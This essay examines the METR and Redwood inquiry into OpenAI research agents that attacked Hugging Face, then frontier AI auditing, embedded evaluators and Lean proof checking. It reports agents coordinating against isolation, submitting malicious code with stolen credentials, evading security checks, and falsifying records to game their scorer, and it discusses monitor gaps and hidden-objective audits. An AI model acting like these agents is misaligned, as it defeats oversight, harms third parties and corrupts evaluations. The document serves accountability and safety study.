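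It also left out why the models had become inclined to act like this. Shortly before, METR had called for inquiries into that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought the central questions after a serious incident should be what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. In the inquiry, one researcher suggested that training the agents to collaborate might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Testing this would require the training details and perhaps a version of the model without that training. The investigators had neither, and the question was outside the scope of their inquiry.

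They could not test the main model either. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had shut down, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. But it also prevented anyone from putting the model back in a similar situation and changing one thing at a time to see when the behaviour stopped, which is the best way to find out why it attacked.

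OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems directly, and had to ask for anything else they needed.

Most of the evidence came late. OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days and then invited the investigators back twice:

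| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the message activity |

The investigators checked whether their set of transcripts was complete by taking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to a transcript. With the early set, they could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the attack, so they knew that most of the activity was missing. With the final set, they matched 99 of a new sample of 100 messages to an agent. An outsider can use this test without knowing how a company chose its documents, as long as there is an independent list of events to sample from.

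Fuller evidence showed Cotra that her initial idea of what had happened was "fundamentally incorrect" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately, or perhaps one agent with several helpers. In fact, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Until the third visit, the investigators also thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some project, when it was actually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

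If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the two days it first planned, the investigators would have published much less, and some of it would probably have been wrong.

### Seventy-two transcripts a day

Three people worked for six days and had 1,300 transcripts to read, along with nearly 3,900 messages and files. Divided evenly, the transcripts alone come to about 72 per person per day, or eight minutes each in a ten-hour day. But almost 1,200 of them were in the set that OpenAI supplied for the last two days, which raised the load to about 200 per person per day and left three minutes for each.

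Nobody could read them at that speed. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. If the average was 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

2,250,000 ÷ 250 = 9,000 minutes, or 150 hours,

for a single transcript. All 1,300 would take 195,000 hours, about 115 years of full-time work. More time on site would have helped the investigators to choose better passages and check them more carefully, but even six months would not have let three people read the whole record.

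The 18 days don't include the time the investigators spent writing and revising their report away from OpenAI's offices, between visits and after the last one. They sent the company six versions between 1 and 21 August. They did most of the analysis on site, and almost all of it through AI.

The investigators used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, in groups of agents that searched the transcripts and wrote summaries. By the final visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in theory to read all 1,300 transcripts once in about ten minutes, on the same assumption about length. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or some $300 per transcript. They warned that relying on OpenAI in this way could weaken the inquiry (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

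METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable" and gives examples. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the problem.

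The choice of model made the problem worse, because GPT-5.6 Sol was helping to write the account and had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have spotted any. Having another company's model also check the analysis would have reduced this risk, though two models can still make the same mistakes.

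The AI analysis agents also gave the investigators well over a thousand more pages to read. These were often hard to follow and did not always put the most important findings first. The investigators ran 12 automated searches through the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. For three of these searches, including the one for agents that had evaded security checks, they had no time to read or use much of the output from the final visit.

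Three people therefore still had to judge the results, much as PHP's security team still had to do the triage. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually picked those parts, so they were likely to miss anything the agents consistently overlooked. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and that the inquiry would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available. The arithmetic supports both claims.

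### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence, a problem nuclear inspectors seldom face when reading an operator's log. In at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7 per cent, agents had made part of the record show something that had not happened. They were trying to deceive their test's automatic scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

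All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials and easy to recognise once someone looked. But their first search for deceptive behaviour missed them, and the investigators discovered the practice only in the last stage of the inquiry. A later search designed to find falsifications still missed at least one case they knew about from elsewhere, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

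A second search, built in a different way, would help to show how much higher. Suppose it found 80 falsified transcripts, and 60 of those were among the original 96. The first search would then have caught 60 out of 80, or three quarters, which suggests a total of about

96 ÷ 0.75 = 128.

This works only if the two searches miss cases independently. If the same model ran both, it might overlook the same subtle falsifications each time, and the estimate would be too low.

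METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the records on a large scale, because it would have expected to find intermediate attempts between the small trials and a perfect deception. That argument is reasonable for this incident, but it would be weaker for more capable agents, which might need fewer trials.

### What the inquiry found out

Despite these limits, the investigators learned things that the public would not otherwise have known, including the agents' motive. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers. News reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal those answers, and OpenAI's own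 report, released the same day as METR's, also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would have stopped an agent looking for the answers, but not one trying to find out how its work would be marked. METR's version seems more reliable on this point, because its investigators looked specifically at agents' stated reasons for joining and published examples of them. Its conclusion still rests largely on AI summaries of AI reasoning. The agents' reasons also varied, and some were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

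The inquiry was better at establishing what happened than why. Investigators could count the agents that took part and check the count by tracing messages, but their account of the agents' reasoning depended on what the agents had written down. It was left to OpenAI to explain how training had led to this behavior, which the company blames on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the inquiry did not include checking the report's claims.

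### What OpenAI's own staff had seen

OpenAI had far better access than the investigators, including all the records and, until late July, the model. Its staff also had several chances to notice the problem earlier, by OpenAI's own account:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security test in which agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
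- On 4 and 5 July, an internal service failed. Responders found that it had been compromised, took it offline and made repairs. Security tests resumed on 7 July.
- The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

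Some OpenAI staff had therefore seen a warning sign 55 days before the company connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Knowledge of MCAS had been similarly split among FAA staff.

People could have acted on these signs without a theory of how neural networks work. A simple rule would have been enough, such as stopping any test when agents communicate or reach the internet without permission, and restarting it only after someone has explained how it happened. The staff on call in June had found the essential facts, but they did not understand why those facts were serious and had no rule requiring them to stop the test.

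This was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because a company that tests tens of thousands of agents at once must see a great deal of odd behaviour, and stopping for all of it would badly disrupt the work. But OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The automatic review system from its commercial products was not running during the tests. When OpenAI later ran that system on a set of the agents' records, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So at least part of the failure came from OpenAI not using tools and information it already had.

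Almost everything known about what the staff saw comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators could not examine it because the agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz complained of a "distinct lack of self-reflection" in OpenAI's report, especially about decisions and safety culture. The report gives dates and technical steps but doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could go on in June. An outside investigator would have wanted to interview them about that.

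### Was the inquiry independent?

The main complaint about the inquiry was that OpenAI controlled it. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that a company with strong personal, institutional and financial incentives had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw. They still credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and called the three researchers some of the most respected in their field.

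OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, except the inquiry's general scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made changes to emphasis and tone as well as corrections.

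The investigators took no payment, although they accepted the credits. They state at the top of the report that, apart from redactions indicated in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Most unusually, they describe their own incentives. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They admit that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but say they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions".

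This candour makes their findings easier to trust, because readers know where to be careful. But an investigator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks for gentleness. This is a mild form of the capture that resident inspectors risk. Readers also can't check the statement about redactions without seeing the redacted material.

The investigators had some leverage because they could publicly report what they had been unable to see. In early August they asked for a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones because assembling more would take substantial extra time. In their next draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then checked their estimate, found it roughly right, and invited them back to study a nearly complete set. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and its staff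 may well have wanted the fuller answer themselves. But the decision was OpenAI's, and another company could have settled for a report with a long list of limitations.

On balance, the inquiry judged the evidence independently but had no authority of its own. Its findings about what the agents did are fairly strong, because the investigators could test how complete their records were and published several conclusions that were uncomfortable for OpenAI. They were not allowed to examine safeguards or management, so the lack of findings about these is not evidence that they were good or bad.

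Some people want a legal basis for such inquiries. Arnold and Llerena, in *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, call for an agency that can investigate AI incidents fully. According to Jackson and Ford, Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in outsiders or share data.

Legal powers would have helped with whatever OpenAI was withholding. An agency could have set its own questions, interviewed the on-call staff, demanded the records from May and from after 13 July, and required OpenAI to keep the main model available for supervised experiments. But it would still have had over a thousand transcripts that no team could read, and nobody could fully explain the model's behaviour. Greenblatt's main conclusion, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, was that good approaches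 to understanding or overseeing large groups of AI agents do not yet exist. An agency would also have needed to hire people who could tell when an AI summary was misleading. The inquiry had three such people in August 2026.

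## Where will qualified AI auditors come from, and what must they be allowed to see?

On 3 December 2026, six AI companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord they signed in September had no deadlines. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the new commitments are still voluntary and that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so the auditors may start before there are agreed standards to check against.

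A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The audit's usefulness depends on who the auditor is and what the company lets them see and publish.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments fall short because they rely on public information and products.

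The audit covers the company as well as the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request is still a risk if thieves can copy it, or if staff ignore alerts from their own monitoring. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit might, for example, check a company's claim that the agents it tests internally cannot reach the internet.

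- At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor could try to get an agent out of one test environment and rule out obvious holes in it, but would have to trust the company about all the others.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. Comparing records from several teams could rule out that the claim holds only for the environment on show.
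- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and might check the company's records against evidence collected independently.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons.

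To rule out deception, an auditor has to confirm that nothing important is missing, including models and training runs that nobody mentioned. This might require a complete account of the company's computing power that the company could not falsify. The investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry had no such check. They measured the gaps in their transcripts against a set of messages that also came from OpenAI.

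Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat it as lapsed once those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, conduct further reviews after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically.

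A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit some of these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make claims about risk in a form that an outsider can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour only because its training taught it to game them.

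Cotra's objection is strongest for the risk that worries her most, AI escaping control. It applies much less to computer security, where specialists have tested companies' defences for decades, or to whether a company follows its own written procedures. An audit that gave one verdict on all three could make its least reliable findings look as sound as its most reliable ones.

### Training auditors and checking their work

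An auditor of frontier AI must understand how the models work, how tests of them go wrong, how attackers break into computers and how companies make decisions. Few people know all of this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia.

Former employees of AI companies have much of the necessary knowledge, but they may own shares in their old employer or hope to return. The paper therefore recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Consulting firms have many more staff and have audited other industries, but they would have to learn how frontier models fail.

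Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture, a consulting company, also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

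To keep standards up as the field grows, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate and specialist endorsements. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. This body could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Funders would pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

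Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, non-profits and companies that evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits. They also know this work better than almost anyone else, and their proposals would subject their own employers to inspection.

Staffing the auditor of auditors is the harder problem, because it would have to recruit from the same small group as the auditors, at least at first. It could save expert time by testing auditors with faults it had planted, because marking such a test is much easier than repeating an audit. But an auditor might then pass by learning to find the sort of fault that examiners plant.

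### How many auditors are there?

Total staff numbers would be a poor measure of the supply of auditors, even at the best-known organisations. METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office all have other work to do, and the three public bodies answer to governments that need the expertise themselves. The five also aren't separate pools of expertise, because METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office.

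The number of people these organisations have placed inside AI companies is a better guide. Six METR staff have access at Anthropic, and six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI. Even with METR's team at OpenAI and smaller or newer groups elsewhere added to these 12, the visible supply of people doing this kind of work is in the dozens at most.

The number of auditors needed depends on how thorough the audits are. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving covered one question at one company and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

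| Permanent team at each company | Auditors needed for six companies |
|---|---|
| 2.5 people, enough for one question at a time | 15 |
| 6 people, like METR's team at Anthropic | 36 |
| 6 people for each of the four kinds of risk | 144 |

Even 144 people would be a tiny profession compared with accountancy. Money is unlikely to limit its size. The promised $2 billion comes to $400 million a year, which would pay for 800 auditors at a generous $500,000 each, although some of it will presumably go on computing power and tools.

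Training evaluators takes longer, because much of their skill is tacit and newcomers learn it by working with experienced people. Suppose 12 experienced evaluators each spend a third of their time training one newcomer, who qualifies after a year, and every qualified evaluator then trains another newcomer each year. In the first year, the original 12 do the evaluation work of only eight people. There are 24 evaluators after one year and 96 after three. If training takes two years instead, there are only 24 after three years.

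These figures are invented, but they show why the deadline matters. Six companies that want qualified auditors within four weeks can mostly hire only people who are already qualified. If there are too few, the companies can share the same few organisations or accept less qualified ones, and a voluntary pledge without accreditation allows both.

People can't learn to audit a training process that no company lets them watch, so restrictive access terms now will mean fewer experienced auditors later.

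### What access is worth

People who argue for giving auditors more access often start with an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read the replies, did not find it.

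The fourth team had black-box access, meaning it saw only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets a reviewer see the model's internal computations. The experiment suggests that white-box access helps a great deal, but one failed team is weak evidence about black-box auditing in general. The successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

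In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested many combinations of data, computing power and access to the model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how many questions or transcripts each probe got, how large it was (their measure of computing power), and how much of the audited model it had access to.

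The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |.

The study used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. More queries and larger probes reduced the error much more than seeing inside the classifier did. This makes sense because the gap between the two groups is defined by the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can count without seeing inside it. If about half of each group gets a yes, the auditor's estimate of the gap has a typical error of about 10 percentage points after 100 queries and 1 point after 10,000.

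The next experiment tested whether an auditor could catch a cheating developer. In 1,500 other classifiers, the developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's real answer to a different one. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated reply as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction and to the internal layers raised the average to about 0.69, which would still often let a determined cheat go undetected.

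The last task was to detect lies by four language models that anyone can download, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the benefit of access came from seeing a single internal layer, the one closest to the output.

| Task | Benefit of more access | Benefit of more data | Benefit of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
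| Catching manipulated answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little beyond the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one layer, then by 0.01 or less for each further layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data. In the lie test, the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. A company that wants to keep most of its model private could therefore bargain with an auditor over how much data and how much access to provide. The trade-off varies by model, though. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model and by only 0.08 for Google's.

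The results also show why auditors should be careful with impressive scores. With all the data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, where the model had been told to deceive, but only 0.67 on other kinds. When the lie consisted of giving a different answer under pressure to avoid harm than under neutral conditions, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often slightly lowered scores on new kinds of lie, probably because the probes had become too specialised.

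A real auditor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as lies and doesn't know which kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. The classifiers took only five inputs each, and the four language models are much smaller than today's frontier systems, so a regulator can't use the exact numbers to decide how much access to require. The broader finding, that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, is more useful. An auditor measuring bias may mostly need to query the model, whereas one who suspects the developer of faking answers needs to see inside it.

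None of these tasks covers the organisation itself. To learn whether staff dismissed a warning, an auditor has to talk to them and read their messages.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started working this way. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and share their conclusions.

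A team of six METR employees uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Earlier terms were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

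METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment with closer access, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, on well-specified tasks. METR staff had interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

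The earlier review was published in full, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The later review, which Anthropic could not veto, had most of its best evidence redacted, probably because its team had seen much more material worth withholding. Counting redactions is therefore a bad way to compare how open two companies are.

METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the central estimate. METR itself considers that estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

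Bot Mutiny's summary mentions two other problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Such a check would be a small step towards the higher assurance levels. A member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. An organisation can do little more than that when its staff and the company's come from the same small field.

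### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic, and each assessor covers its own subject.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Publication |
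|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions but not block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures its own monitors missed | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
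| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | One public report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. One limit, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

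NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

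Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of old transcripts. The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce agrees. It may well be enough to judge whether the tests are any good, but not to find out how staff respond to alarms, which was one of the main unanswered questions after the Hugging Face attack.

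Transluce can't publish its results on internal models, which is a bigger problem for the public. Companies use their most capable models themselves long before they sell them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased one. Transluce will examine at least one internal model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take disputes about access or redactions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving the board a full report and everyone else a redacted one. This arrangement works if the committee has the expertise to understand the report and is willing to act on it.

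OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Helping people understand models is valuable whoever pays for it, but the public should not count this work as an independent audit.

### Learning more or depending less

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. They used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. By then a dangerous model might already have caused harm inside the company, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did during testing. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending questions to a model. Apollo would benefit if companies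 accepted this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks working inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

Working inside a company makes evaluators dependent on it. Bank examiners with desks inside the bank still relied on it to tell them where to look, and embedded evaluators also rely on the company for their computers, their data and their next invitation. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Refusing fees protects METR from one kind of pressure, but it acknowledged in its November report that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

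Outside researchers can publish what they like and don't need to stay on good terms with anyone. Many more of them can take part because they don't need a desk or a security clearance. But they see only what customers see, and in the manipulation experiment that was not enough to detect a developer that faked its answers.

The two groups can check each other to some extent. Since Transluce may publish results only about released models, outsiders could repeat some of its tests on the same models and compare. If the results differed, either the public version behaves differently from the one Transluce tested or one side made a mistake. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

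However, the same few organisations do most of the assessment work inside AI companies. METR is assessing Anthropic and OpenAI, and its pilot in early 2026 also covered Google and Meta. This has advantages. An evaluator who has worked at several companies can tell which practices are unusually weak, and a company that shut METR out would have to explain why its rivals had not.

If METR's methods miss a certain kind of bad behaviour, they will probably miss it at every company METR assesses. This would be a common-cause failure across much of the industry, so clean reports on six companies from one evaluator would provide less assurance than clean reports from six evaluators using different methods. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. These organisations will reduce the danger only if they look for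 different problems from METR or use different methods. An accreditation scheme that trained everyone in METR's methods would increase the number of auditors but leave the shared blind spot in place.

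## Can a proof checker or an AI reviewer stand in for people who understand?

Training auditors takes years, so it matters how much of their work a machine could do. Mathematics provides the best example of checking without understanding. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Its AI model Claude had found the proof and written the 70-page paper. No human mathematician had checked it yet, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). Mathematicians still had good reason to accept the theorem that day, because a small program had confirmed every step.

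### A theorem that nobody had read

The theorem concerns two formulas for square grids of numbers. In a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, and a computer adding a billion of them a second would need 77 years. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable shortcut built from additions and multiplications.

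Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound that Claude proved. For a grid with n rows, the number of operations is at least

2^(k × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant k greater than 0. Any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰, equals 2^(100 × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n, the bound eventually overtakes n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

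Both companies also wrote their proofs in the language of Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic's formal version has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

### How a proof checker works

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem and the definitions it needs in a formal language. A person or an AI then supplies a proof, using any tools they like, and Lean's outer software expands it into a long series of elementary steps. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

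Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, without knowing how the solver found the solution.

If the proof checker's kernel is correct and accepts the proof, and the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, the theorem is true, even if an unreliable or dishonest model wrote the proof. Nobody has to trust the model or follow the argument.

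Proof checkers are valuable because mathematicians already lacked the time to verify every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, a panel of referees would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Writing a formal version that a computer could check took about 20 work-years, mostly of human labour, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and at ten seconds a line, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to read it.

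### The abc dispute

Mathematicians have also had the opposite problem, a proof that almost nobody but its author could follow. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture limits how often d is so much smaller than c. For every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε).

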